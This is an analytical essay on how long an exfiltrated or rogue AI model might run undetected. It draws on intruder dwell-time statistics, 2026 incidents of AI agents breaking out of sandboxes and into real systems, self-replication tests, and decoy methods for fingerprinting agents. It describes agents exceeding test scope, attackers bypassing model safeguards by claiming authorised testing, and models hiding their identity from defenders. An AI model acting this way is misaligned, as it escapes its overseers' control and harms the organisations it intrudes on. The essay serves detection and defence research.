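# How long could an exfiltrated AI model run undetected on the open internet?

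## What does it mean for a model to run undetected?

No one knows how long a copy of an AI model that left its developer's control could run on other people's computers before anyone noticed. No case is publicly known, so any estimate has to start from measurements of related events, such as how long human intruders stay inside company networks before someone finds them. The answer also depends on what counts as noticing, since several people could each come across a different piece of the event, weeks apart.

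A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that training produces. To get an answer or an action from the model, someone has to load the weights onto suitable computers and run them, which is called inference. People who use a commercial chatbot normally don't have access to the weights. They send a request over the internet, and the developer, or a cloud company working for it, does the inference. But anyone who has the file and suitable computers can run the model without the developer.

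Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of weights out of the developer's systems, whether by outside thieves, an employee or conceivably the model itself. Redwood Research, in *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, describes what might follow as a "rogue external deployment", in which the model runs on hardware that its developer does not control and further training removes its safety training. A rogue instance is a running copy that no authorised person controls, whether thieves run it for their own ends or no human is behind it. "Rogue" here refers to who is in control and implies nothing about motive. People dispute the word, and Goncalves De Oliviera, in *What do the latest "rogue AI" security incidents mean for businesses?*, urged scepticism about the whole story of models that have "gone rogue".

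Exfiltration differs from two related cases. A rogue instance of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, could exist without any exfiltration, so its developer would have no theft to detect. In a rogue internal deployment, the weights stay in the developer's own data centre, but the model runs there without the developer's oversight. Detecting this is a different problem because the developer owns the machines and can inspect them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, studied this internal risk with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

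### Four events that go by the name of escape

Nobody has reported that copies of OpenAI's or Anthropic's models are loose on the internet, though a reader could easily conclude this from a photo caption The Irish Times published in August 2026. The caption, in *AI apes fiction as OpenAI and Anthropic models go rogue* (2026), said that experimental models "had escaped into the wider web" without the two developers "being aware of it". At the end of November, Miner (2026), in *"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories*, sorted the year's headlines into four stories, none of which was about a copied model running somewhere on its own: an agent exploiting a weakness in its containment, a misconfigured test, a "host-trust handoff" involving the coding tool Cursor, and a controlled study with a decoy.

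For the question of detection it helps to ask, of any such story, where the inference takes place.

An AI agent, a model that can use tools to carry out many steps on a computer without a person guiding each one, can break into systems it has no permission to enter. McKerchar recounts in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found three cases in its own test records in which Claude had compromised the real systems of outside organisations. An agent does not need to escape to do this kind of harm. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access in one set of tests. Scientific American reported that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took actions outside the test's scope, which included contacting real people with malicious files.

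In a break-out, an agent gets out of its test environment, usually called a sandbox. This has also happened, though less often than the headlines suggest. Of the incidents public by early August, only the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, involved an AI "breaking out", according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*. That attack was also a break-in. OpenAI had launched all of the roughly 700 agents that took part, and the attack wound down after many of their runs ended, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In break-ins and break-outs like these, the agent's commands reach the outside world but the model itself stays where it was, so the developer can stop the agent by stopping its runs.

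People can steal a model's weights without the help of an AI agent. Two reported intrusions came close to this. In early 2023 someone broke into an internal OpenAI forum and took details about the design of the company's technology, though apparently no training data or algorithms, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024). In 2026 a group of outsiders used Anthropic's Mythos model without permission, partly by guessing its online location. techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* (2026), which relays reporting by Bloomberg, distinguishes this from "wholesale theft of the model". The distinction matters because a developer can revoke access to a model it hosts but can't take back stolen weights.

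As of December 2026, no public report describes intruders stealing the weights of a closed model from a leading developer. This is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened, because a successful thief would have good reason to keep quiet and a developer that had not noticed the theft could not announce it.

The remaining case is a model running itself on computers its developer does not control. Because inference happens on those computers, the developer cannot shut it off. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026), published in October, gives a similar list. It says that breaking in and breaking out have already happened, while "full escape" and "insider infiltration" remain "hypothetical but perhaps nearby". The list omits theft by people, presumably because it covers only cases where the AI is the rogue actor. Nothing in Miner's survey seven weeks later changes that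 assessment. But here too, the public record would look the same if there were a rogue instance that nobody had found.

### Several clocks

If a model were exfiltrated, at least five different moments could mark the end of its "undetected" period, and there is no reason to expect them to fall close together.

Detection means that someone notices activity that should not be there. The developer may notice that someone has copied the weights, the owner of the host (the computer running the copy) may notice an unauthorised workload, or a victim may notice something the model does, such as a fraud or an intrusion. Recognition means establishing that an AI model acting without authorisation is behind the activity. Containment means stopping the activity and removing the intruder's access.

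An invented case shows how far apart these can be. On day 0 a copy of a model's weights leaves its developer. On day 1 the copy starts running on an engineering firm's server, and some days later another copy starts elsewhere. On day 12 one of the copies gets into an insurance company's customer database.

| Clock | Stops on | What someone knows by then |
|---|---|---|
| Host's owner | Day 8 | The engineering firm finds strange software using its processors, takes it for an illicit cryptocurrency miner, wipes the server and tells nobody |
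| Victim | Day 19 | The insurer finds an intruder in its database and suspects a criminal gang |
| Developer | Day 34 | An engineer checking old network logs sees that a very large transfer went out on day 0 |
| Recognition | Day 48 | Investigators connect the insurer's intruder with the missing weights |
| Containment | Day 62 | The last running copy goes offline |

Security firms usually report dwell time, the number of days between an intruder's first access to a system and the first detection of the intrusion. The dwell time was seven days at the engineering firm (day 1 to day 8) and seven at the insurer (day 12 to day 19). Nobody knew that a model was loose until 47 days after it first ran, and it kept running for another two weeks, so the two dwell times, though correct, understate how long the whole incident lasted. Dwell time covers only one system, and a program that runs in several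 places, or that outlives the loss of one host, can last much longer than any of its dwell times.

Some kinds of detection may not apply in a given case. The developer of an open-weight model has no theft to discover. If thieves run stolen weights in their own data centre, there is no unwitting host to notice the model, and if they use it quietly, there may be no victim to complain.

No weights left anyone's control in the real incidents of 2026, but they show that a breach can be detected before anyone knows that an AI agent was involved, and that it can take longer still to learn that the agent acted alone. *Why the OpenAI escape is the most worrying AI mishap yet* (The Economist, 2026) reports that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an attacker had used an AI agent to breach its systems, and that only on 21 July did it emerge that no human was involved. The models were identified when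 OpenAI disclosed that they were its own, according to *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Anthropic also discovered its incidents through its own checks. McKerchar writes that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's staff reviewed 141,006 past test runs and found three compromises, the earliest from April.

Both companies could do this because they had been running the models themselves, and Anthropic had transcripts to read. A rogue instance runs its inference on someone else's machine, and any record it leaves is on that machine, whose owner may not know what to look for. This is a reason to treat the recognition times of 2026 as favourable cases.

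Without the developer's transcripts, a defender would have to recognise the model by other signs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists several, including efforts to avoid shutdown and the unauthorised acquisition of resources, for example by obtaining elevated permissions, recruiting human helpers or exfiltrating data. But human criminals do most of these things too. A defender who sees stolen credentials and a new foothold on a server has detected an intrusion but learned little about who or what is behind it. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, written for the same institute, Verma (2026) argued in December that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what the models can do.

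To contain a model that has copied itself, defenders have to disable every copy, not just any they happen to find first, as Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*.

### Where the worry came from

The idea that a model might keep itself running predates these incidents. In July 2023 METR, then known as ARC Evals, proposed studying "autonomous replication and adaptation". *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) recounts that METR meant the capacity of AI agents to "acquire resources, create copies of themselves, and adapt to novel challenges" outside the laboratory. The original framework did not require a model to steal its own weights. Its tasks included writing an agent that called OpenAI's models over the internet, and making that agent restart whenever its machine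 did. Such an agent would depend on OpenAI for every step of inference, so OpenAI could cut it off.

Anthropic's version of the idea put more weight on hacking and deception, and on whether a model could survive "in the absence of human intervention to stop the model". That condition makes sense for a test of ability, but it leaves out how soon a human would intervene.

METR returned to the subject in 2024 with a threat model called rogue replication, in which agents acquire resources, evade shutdown and, according to the Longterm Wiki's summary, might grow to the equivalent of millions of human workers. The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a set of 20 evaluations, followed a year later. *RepliBench* divides replication into four abilities: obtaining the weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing a working copy on new machines, and persistence, meaning keeping access to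 those machines and staying out of human control for extended periods. The best of the seven models tested had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families. Models handled cloud providers' websites well, but did worse at bypassing identity checks and realistic defences around weights, and at setting up copies that would keep running.

Persistence is the ability closest to running undetected, but the institute did not measure it in days. In one of its persistence tasks, the model had to build a control system for a network of machines to a fixed specification, inside a sandbox. In May 2026, Air and colleagues went further and had open-weight models hack into machines and install working copies of themselves. The researchers had deliberately made these machines vulnerable and left them without defensive layers, and nobody was trying to detect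 the models.

Developers' safety rules now give autonomous replication less formal weight than they did in 2023, while tests show that models have become much better at it. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's policy first treated the ability as a trigger for stricter safeguards, then downgraded it to a checkpoint, and in 2026 dropped it from those thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up a release.

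Researchers have tested whether a model can copy itself, but there is hardly any evidence on how long a copy would last among people who were not expecting it. A direct experiment would mean releasing a model onto strangers' computers without their consent. The available evidence is indirect, and it covers some kinds of detection better than others. Security firms have years of data on how long human intruders go undetected, which bear on what a victim would notice. Cases of people misusing cloud accounts, neglected servers and home devices bear on what a host's owner would notice. The only evidence on recognition comes from the handful of AI break-ins in 2026.

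## How long do human intruders go unnoticed?

In about half of the break-ins that the security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025, the intruder had been inside for at least two weeks before anyone noticed. For espionage, the median time before detection, known as dwell time, was about four months. Organisations hire Mandiant, which Google owns, to find out what intruders have done and remove them. Its annual reports go back to 2010, so they also show how dwell times have changed. Other security firms publish shorter dwell times, mainly because they have different clients and see different attacks.

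### How investigators date an intrusion

Investigators usually arrive after the intruder has been detected, so they know when the dwell time ended but have to work out when it began. They search the victim's records for the intruder's earliest trace. In 87% of the cases covered by Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), the company's incident response team, Unit 42, needed evidence from at least two separate sources, and in complex cases from as many as ten.

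Logs often don't go back far enough to show when an intruder got in. Missing logs were among the most common problems in *Nowhere, man* (2026), the security company Sophos' yearly account of its own cases, partly because some firewalls keep logs for only seven days by default, and a few for only 24 hours. Elsewhere 90 days is standard, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), and skilled intruders also clear logs and disguise the changes they make to files. If someone got in 200 days before detection and the logs cover only the last 90, investigators may date the entry too late. Or they may find no start date, and the intrusion presumably drops out of the statistics. Both problems make dwell times look shorter than they are, and the statistics also leave out intrusions that nobody ever detected.

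Stolen passwords also complicate the start date. Criminals may steal a password long before anyone uses it, and dwell time leaves out that delay. In 42% of its cases, Sophos knew that the intruder had valid credentials but not how the intruder got them.

In some attacks one group breaks in and passes the access to a second group, so the time that intruders go unnoticed can be counted from either group's arrival. The choice now makes little difference, because the median gap between the two arrivals fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to *M-Trends 2026*, Google's announcement of that year's report (Kutscher, 2026).

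Nearly all of these firms summarise their cases with a median, the value that half of the cases fall below. Suppose a firm investigates five intrusions, which lasted 2, 5, 14, 122 and 393 days. The median is 14 days and the mean is 107. If the longest intrusion had lasted three years, the median would still be 14 days, but the mean would rise to 248. A median describes a typical case well but contains almost no information about the longest ones. This is a serious gap for rogue instances, because one copy that survives for a year may matter more than ten that last a week.

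The median also depends on which cases the firm gets. Adding two ransomware attacks of three days each to the five intrusions above would lower the median from 14 days to 5, even if nobody had become better at detecting spies.

### Mandiant's figures for 2025

*M-Trends 2026* draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations into targeted attacks between January and December 2025. Intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days worldwide, up from 11 the year before. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to cyber spies and North Korean IT workers, with each group going undetected for a median of 122 days.

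Dwell times vary widely around the overall median. In 2024, victims learned of 45.1% of intrusions within a week, according to Cybernexum's *M-Trends 2025* (2025), a summary of Mandiant's previous report. Mandiant says that this share fell marginally in 2025 and that dwell times shifted towards the range of one week to six months. SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the growth was in cases that stayed hidden for one to six months.

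By these numbers, detection slows sharply after the first week. If 45.1% of the 2024 intrusions were discovered within seven days, then about 8% of those still hidden were found on an average day that week. The median that year was 11 days, so only about another 5% of all the intrusions were discovered over the next four days, or two to three per cent of the remainder per day. This calculation is rough and relies on a second-hand figure, but it suggests that Mandiant's cases include both intruders who reveal themselves almost at once and others who are much harder to find. An intruder who has gone unnoticed for a week is probably one of the second kind, so the typical case overall is a poor guide to how much longer it will last.

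Espionage accounts for many of the slow cases. Spies made up 16% of the attacker groups Mandiant observed in 2025, double their 2024 share, while the share seeking money fell from 55% to 41%. These are shares of groups, so they don't show what fraction of investigations involved spies. Some espionage groups keep their foothold on edge devices, such as routers and VPN gateways, that can't run endpoint monitoring. Dwell times averaged 393 days in cases involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor used on such devices.

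North Korean IT workers take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities to earn money for the North Korean state (Kutscher 2025, *M-Trends 2025*). Some use deepfakes to get through the hiring process, according to Palo Alto Networks. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that in several of Mandiant's cases the worker kept the job for more than a year. These workers have contracts and logins, and colleagues may deal with them every day, but the employer doesn't notice who they really are. In the terms used for rogue models, the 122 days are therefore closer to a time to recognition than to a time to detection.

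### From 146 days to 10, and back up to 14

The median dwell time, which is how long an intruder goes unnoticed, was 146 days in 2015, according to SecurityWeek. It had fallen to 16 days by 2022 and 10 in 2023, then rose to 11 in 2024 and 14 in 2025. When Reed (2023) wrote about dwell times for IBM, a median of just over two weeks was a record low and counted as good news.

According to Reed, Mandiant's explanation at the time was that organisations had become better at working together and sharing information about attacks. Intruders have also become faster, which shortens dwell times even if defenders look no harder. Sophos attributes the short dwell times in its own data to both attackers and defenders. In its latest cases, thieves typically took data about 79 hours after the attack began, and someone detected the attack less than two hours later. If the theft or whatever the thieves did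 next exposes them, thieves who work faster get caught sooner.

Another Sophos measurement supports the same conclusion. Attackers usually try to reach Active Directory, the system that manages accounts and permissions on many company networks, because controlling it gives them access to much of the rest of the network. In 2025 they made the attempt after a median of 3.4 hours, 70% faster than a year earlier, but the time from that attempt to detection grew by 16%.

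Ransomware attacks are the clearest case of intruders revealing themselves, because the attackers encrypt the victim's files and demand payment to restore them. In 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases in 2025, the victim first learned of the intrusion from the attackers. Kutscher reported that in 2024 the median dwell time was five days when attackers of any kind announced themselves, against 11 days overall. Cybernexum gives a median of six days for all ransomware cases that year.

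These announcements can account for only a small part of the fall in the median since 2015. Mandiant (2025) advertised an analysis of their effect on the median, and the published figures allow a rough check. Attackers revealed the intrusion themselves in 14% of all 2025 cases. In the remaining cases, the median was about nine days when the victim noticed first and 25 when an outsider did, according to Help Net Security, so the median for all of those cases must lie between about nine and 25 days. Even 25 days is far below the 2015 median of 146.

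Ransomware as a whole probably has a larger effect than this. Victims will notice when their files suddenly stop opening, even without a ransom note, and such cases may count as the victim's own discovery. But ransomware made up only 13% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, which limits how far it can lower the median across all cases.

Ransomware gangs don't account for all the announcements, either. If 13% of cases involved ransomware and attackers announced themselves in 44% of those, that is about 6% of all cases, less than half of the 14% in which attackers announced themselves. Most of the rest presumably came from thieves who steal data without encrypting it and threaten to publish it. In September 2025, one group sent extortion emails to companies that used Oracle's business software. Help Net Security reports that Mandiant found evidence of break-ins from as early as August. The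 group contacted its victims only after it had data to sell back to them.

Extortion without encryption is becoming more common. Attackers used encryption in 78% of Unit 42's extortion cases in 2025, down from 92% the year before. Those who skip it work faster and more quietly, and defenders lose a signal they used to rely on, according to Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026). The effect on dwell times is unclear, since the thieves still have to contact the victim to get paid.

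Google's own accounts give two possible explanations for the recent rise in Mandiant's median. Kutscher suggests that intruders have become more sophisticated, particularly at evading defences. The report points to the number of espionage and North Korean cases. A larger share of espionage cases would raise the median even if each spy were as easy to find as before. Espionage groups' share has doubled, which makes this explanation plausible, but the two are hard to separate without the medians for spies in both years.

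### Why other firms report shorter dwell times

Sophos reports that intruders went unnoticed for a median of three days in 661 cases between November 2024 and October 2025. Of the organisations affected, 84% had fewer than 1,000 employees. About a third of the cases came from Sophos's incident response service, which firms call when they already know or suspect that something is wrong, and the median for these was five days. The others came from customers whose systems Sophos monitors all the time, and their median was two days.

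Adding a new group of clients can change a published median. In an earlier edition of the report, Sophos' median fell from four days to two, which SecurityBrief UK attributes to the company including its monitored customers for the first time. A year later the combined median rose to three days, while the median for incident response cases alone fell from seven to five. The headline figure therefore showed the wrong trend for firms that call for help after an attack.

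In the earlier edition, ransomware had a shorter dwell time than other attacks in incident response cases, with a median of 4 days against 11.5, according to Black Hat Middle East and Africa's *Detection at dusk* (2025). Among monitored customers, ransomware had the longer dwell time, at 3 days against 1. A likely reason is that an attack only counts as ransomware if the attackers get far enough to use it. When Sophos' analysts stop an intruder on the first day, nobody finds out what the intruder was going to do, and the case is recorded as a network breach. An attack's recorded type therefore depends partly on its dwell time, so comparisons between types need some care.

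Unit 42's clients are large organisations, and their own security teams have usually asked for its help. The median dwell time in its cases fell from 26.5 days in 2021 to 13 in 2023 and seven in 2024, Black Hat Middle East and Africa reports. For 2025, Palo Alto Networks gives a median of two days from the first compromise to confirmed data theft. This measures how fast attackers work rather than dwell time, as the victim may not notice for some time afterwards. In the fastest quarter of cases, attackers stole data within 72 minutes, compared with almost five hours a year earlier.

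| Series | Whose cases | What it measures | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, 2025 | Targets of deliberate attacks in more than 16 industries, with many espionage cases | Dwell time | 14 days |
| Unit 42, 2024, from Black Hat Middle East and Africa | Clients of a team that works with large organisations | Dwell time | 7 days |
| Sophos, incident response, 2024–25 | Mostly smaller firms that called for help | Dwell time | 5 days |
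| Sophos, monitored customers, 2024–25 | Mostly smaller firms under constant watch | Dwell time | 2 days |
| Unit 42, 2025, from Palo Alto Networks | Large organisations whose security teams asked for help | First compromise to confirmed data theft | 2 days |

The differences between the rows mostly make sense. Foreign intelligence services presumably take less interest in a building firm with 200 employees than in a telecommunications company, so Sophos sees fewer patient intruders than Mandiant. This may also be why Mandiant's median rose in 2025 while the median for Sophos' incident response cases fell.

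Intruders went unnoticed for a median of two days at firms that Sophos monitored constantly, compared with five days at firms that called it for help. This is probably the most useful comparison for estimating how long a rogue instance could last, because both sets of cases come from the same company in the same year. Other differences may explain some of the gap, since firms that pay for monitoring may take more care, and firms that call for help may do so only once an attack is serious. But the gap is a reason to expect a copy's survival to depend heavily on whose machine it is running on.

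### Which intruder would a rogue model resemble?

Ransomware gangs seem like a poor comparison, because they have to reveal themselves to get paid, whereas a rogue instance would normally have no reason to. It would be more like a spy, since being discovered could mean losing the access that everything else depends on.

Espionage also has no natural end point. Thieves who have taken data and sent their demand are mostly finished, but a spy can keep collecting until someone interferes, and a model could keep running. Help Net Security reports that the intruders who went unnoticed longest in Mandiant's cases used tools already on the victim's systems and behaved like legitimate administrators. A model that can administer computers could presumably do the same.

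Spies, however, can choose quiet places to hide. Many of the longest intrusions took place on network equipment that can't run security software and has far too little computing power for a large model. A spy's program can also sit idle for weeks, while a model uses a great deal of computing power whenever it does anything. The host's owner might notice the load or the bill even without suspecting an intruder. The espionage figures come from intruders who didn't need that much computing power.

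Espionage dwell times are more relevant to a victim whose data the model is trying to steal than to the owner of the machine it runs on. A model could do its inference on one computer and break into another over the internet, as a human spy would. There would be little to detect on the second computer except the intrusion itself.

The 122-day median also describes professional groups, many with government backing and years of practice, and an AI model may not match their skill. Models have become very capable at breaking into systems, but a spy has to do more than that, and tests of replication have hardly measured whether models can stay hidden from people who are looking for them. Sophos argues that generative AI has so far mainly given attackers more speed and volume, and that unskilled attackers who use it create noise that helps defenders. An AI agent working quickly through a network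 might set off the same alarms as a hurried criminal. The argument applies less to a skilled agent that takes its time.

A rogue instance may also need things that a spy gets from an employer. It needs computers to run on, and has to pay for them if it can't take them over. If it raised the money by fraud or extortion, its victims would have reason to complain, and its dwell times would probably be closer to a criminal's.

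If the model earned the money by working, it would be better compared to the North Korean IT workers. A model that rented servers under a false name and did remote jobs would be a customer of one company and a contractor for another. Both companies would know it was there but would have to discover that it was not the person it claimed to be, which took a median of 122 days with human impostors. The comparison is weaker because the North Korean workers are people, who can join a video call as themselves or with a changed face. Identity checks were also a weak point for the models in *RepliBench*, though models have improved a great deal since then.

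All of these dwell times are for human intruders who had at most some help from AI. Mandiant did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI, and Sophos could verify only one use of generative AI by an attacker, a deepfake video that the target promptly reported. Palo Alto Networks, by contrast, writes that attackers moved from experimenting with AI to using it routinely that year, though it concedes that investigators can't see much of this use. Even in its account, people still directed the attacks.

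The espionage median is probably the best human benchmark for a copy that stays quiet, or that breaks into other systems slowly and carefully from a machine nobody is checking. But a copy that landed on a monitored company's servers and began stealing money or attacking other machines at full speed would be more like the intruders in Sophos' cases, most of whom went unnoticed for less than a week.

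## Who notices an intrusion, and who would notice a rogue model?

Victims found the intruder themselves in 52% of the break-ins that Mandiant investigated in 2025. An outsider told them in another 34%, and the attackers told them in the remaining 14%. A rogue model would have little reason to announce itself, and some of the outsiders who catch human intruders might not recognise a model. The developer is the outsider most likely to recognise it, but can no longer see most of what the model does once the weights run on someone else's computers.

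### Victims, outsiders and attackers

A year earlier, victims had found the intruder in only 43% of cases. Kutscher takes the rise as a sign that organisations can see more of what happens on their own systems.

| Who first noticed | 2024 | 2025 | 2025, without attackers' announcements | 2025, ransomware only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victim | 43% | 52% | 60% | 41% |
| An outsider | 43% | 34% | 40% | 15% |
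| Nobody, until the attackers announced it | 14% | 14% | – | 44% |

Intrusions last longer when an outsider reports them than when the victim notices first. CSO Online's *Faster attacks and ‘recovery denial’ ransomware reshape threat landscape* (2026) reports a median of 25 days for the first group in 2025 and 9 days for the second. The 2024 medians were 26 and 10 days. Outsiders can only report intrusions that the victim hasn't found yet, and by then the victim has found most of the easy ones, so the longer median doesn't mean that outsiders are slow.

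Both of these medians fell by a day and more of the cases were in the faster group, yet the overall median rose from 11 days to 14. This is possible because medians don't combine the way averages do. It could happen if attackers waited longer before announcing themselves, or if fewer of the slower cases came to light in the second week. Either way, the growing share of victims who catch their own intruders doesn't mean that intruders in general have less time.

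The cases that attackers didn't announce may better indicate who would discover an intruder who stays silent. Victims discovered 60% of these cases and outsiders discovered 40%. If we also exclude all ransomware cases, which were 13% of all cases, the split is nearly the same, at 59% to 41%.

But leaving those cases out overstates how well defenders detect intrusions. In 14% of cases, nobody had noticed by the time the attackers made contact, and these intrusions would have lasted longer if the attackers had kept quiet. Their silence would have raised the share of intrusions still hidden after two weeks from 50% to at most 64%. Half of all the 2025 intrusions came to light within 14 days. Even if that half included every announced case, and all of those would otherwise have stayed hidden past day 14, 36% of intrusions would still have come to light within two weeks.

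All of this describes organisations that could afford to hire Mandiant. The owner of a neglected server may have no security staff, so an outsider would have to notice the intrusion. Outsiders tend to notice things that leave the victim's network, such as stolen data offered for sale or traffic to a server that investigators already know. A rogue instance that used a machine only for inference might leave them much less evidence.

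### What a developer sees while it hosts the model

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected spies using its model Claude to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operation targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

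The spies chose the targets, and Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Their software, built around Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, split each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to many copies of Claude at once. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the spies told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing an exploit and getting in, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and giving approval.

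The group was eventually detected because its attack was sustained. Anthropic then spent ten days determining the operation's extent. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and coordinated with the authorities. In its statistics, Mandiant would count an intrusion as externally detected if the victim first learned of it from such a notification.

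The account gives no start date for the campaign, so the dwell time is unknown. Anthropic concedes that the cover story hid the group long enough for it to launch its attacks.

For rogue models, the kind of evidence matters more than the date. Anthropic could tell that an AI was doing the work because it could see the requests. At the peak there were thousands, at several operations per second, which is faster than any person could type. Far more data went into the model than text came out, which meant that Claude was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to someone. The victims couldn't see the requests, and the attack on their side consisted mostly of standard open-source tools that human security testers also use. They might have noticed the speed, but would have had a hard time telling which model was responsible or who was paying for it.

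If the same spies had stolen Claude's weights and run them on their own servers, Anthropic would have received no requests, so it would have had no pattern to notice and no account to ban. After the campaign, the company improved its classifiers, programs that look for signs of misuse in traffic. But these work only on traffic that passes through systems Anthropic controls, and thieves would be unlikely to install them on their own servers. Anthropic would also have no traffic to inspect if a copy were running itself on servers outside the company's control.

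The developer would still know the model best, including how it writes and what it tends to do. That knowledge could help others recognise it, but only if they had already found it and thought to ask the developer.

Even when Anthropic hosts the model, cutting off access doesn't necessarily end an intrusion. There was evidence that the group had handed its footholds to other teams, who could presumably carry on without Claude.

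A developer that hosts a model may still not see everything people do with it. Anthropic stresses that it can see only how Claude is used, so it would have missed any part of the campaign that ran on another company's model. It also doesn't see every use of Claude. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, versions of Claude for US national security work run in classified clouds, and the company did not monitor how people used them.

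### Security firms have relied on careless attackers

Security firms can trace attackers without the developer's logs if the attackers leave their own exposed. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike, a large security company, traced four previously unknown groups that used AI agents between May and August 2026. CrowdStrike could trace them because each group had left its attack software in a folder that anyone on the internet could open.

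One of the groups compromised at least 15 healthcare organisations in Argentina. It used one Claude agent to choose the next task and another to carry it out. When defences blocked the agent's first attempt inside one network, it switched to a different approach 29 seconds later. Seventeen minutes after that, it had obtained five password hashes, the scrambled form in which systems store passwords.

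The exposed folders also showed that the groups mostly used versions of Claude, along with DeepSeek's open-weight models, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which relays reporting by WIRED. The groups often got past the models' safeguards by claiming that the work was authorised security testing, much as the spies had done a year earlier. It isn't public whether Anthropic had already noticed any of the four groups. Columbus asked the company but had no answer by publication.

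The DeepSeek part is the closest to a rogue instance, because no developer is watching when a group runs an open-weight model on its own machines. CrowdStrike still found the activity, which is some evidence that defenders can detect it without a developer's help, but it relied on mistakes that a more careful group would not have made. In another campaign, Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 identified a DeepSeek model from session logs and configuration files that the attacker had exposed by accident. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes that case and points out that a defender with access only to the attacked systems would have had to infer the model from its requests and commands.

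Security firms have found other campaigns this autumn. In October, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) described a group that used DeepSeek and a second commercial model against several high-value targets. In November, Dekel and Fakterman wrote in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (2026) that the autonomous agents they had tracked used standard tools but left distinctive traces. If such traces prove reliable, defenders will depend less on attackers' carelessness. So far, though, in most campaigns where someone has publicly explained how the model was identified, the attackers had left a folder unsecured. The number of campaigns in which attackers avoided this mistake is unknown.

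A rogue instance could be careless too. Its server would hold a very large file of weights and probably a record of what it had been doing. Anyone with some knowledge of AI could learn a lot by examining the machine, but the difficulty is getting someone to examine it.

### Decoys for AI agents

A honeypot is a computer that defenders put on the internet for intruders to attack. It has no legitimate users, so nearly everyone who tries to get in has bad intentions. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, adapted honeypots to find AI agents among the many ordinary bots and human hackers that attack them. Their servers were deliberately vulnerable and contained hidden instructions that a language model might obey but a person or a simple program would ignore. The researchers also measured how quickly each visitor replied.

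Hidden instructions work less well as developers train their models to resist them. In November 2026, Pasquini and colleagues therefore tried decoys that offer something an attacker wants, such as a set of passwords, only after the visitor fills in a form or writes a short explanation. An agent has to produce text to get the passwords, and that text differs from model to model.

They call each such step a gate and measure its usefulness by comparing what different attackers enter. A gate scores 0 if all attackers answer in the same way and 1 if their answers never overlap. The score is the total variation distance between two attackers' answers, averaged over all pairs of attackers. Suppose a gate asks for the reason for a visit, and the only answers are "maintenance" and "audit". One model writes "maintenance" 90% of the time and another 20% of the time. The distance is 0.9 minus 0.2, or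 0.7. If the two models are equally common, a defender who sees one answer and makes the best guess about which model wrote it will be right 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Longer answers give the defender many more differences to work with.

The decoys first prompt the agent to say which model it is, as if this were a routine part of connecting, and agents often answer. If the answer is missing or implausible, a program breaks the agent's writing into short sequences, counts them, and finds the known model whose writing is most similar. With 15 candidate models, the two methods together identified the correct one about 90% of the time, compared with about 7% for random guessing. The researchers tested the writing comparison on tasks or surrounding software that were new to the program.

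They also identified the harness, the surrounding software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands. When choosing among four candidates, they were right in 92% of runs. When they told six of the models to give a false name, the answers to the direct question became useless, but the models' writing still gave useful evidence.

This is probably the most promising way for an outsider to recognise a model without the developer's logs, but so far the evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers ran the attacking agents themselves. The accuracy figures don't measure how often or how soon a rogue instance would come across a decoy. An instance doing remote work from a hijacked server would have no reason to attack anything, so the decoys would never detect it.

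An agent may also recognise a decoy machine. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an AI attacker identified common decoys in 97% of cases when its instructions included clues about what to look for, and in 19% without them. It isn't clear how much this affects their own decoys, which imitate working services.

The program compares writing with samples from a list of known models, so it could recognise a stolen, unreleased model only if the developer supplied samples. Even then, false matches would be common. Suppose the missing model is one of the 15 on the list and has no legitimate users. Over some period, the decoys receive 1,000 visits from the other 14 models and one from the missing model. If the program misidentifies 10% of visits and spreads its errors evenly, it will wrongly report the missing model about seven times and correctly report it about 0.9 times on average, so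 roughly one report in nine would be correct. Repeated matches from the same machine would be much stronger evidence, because chance errors should scatter across the list.

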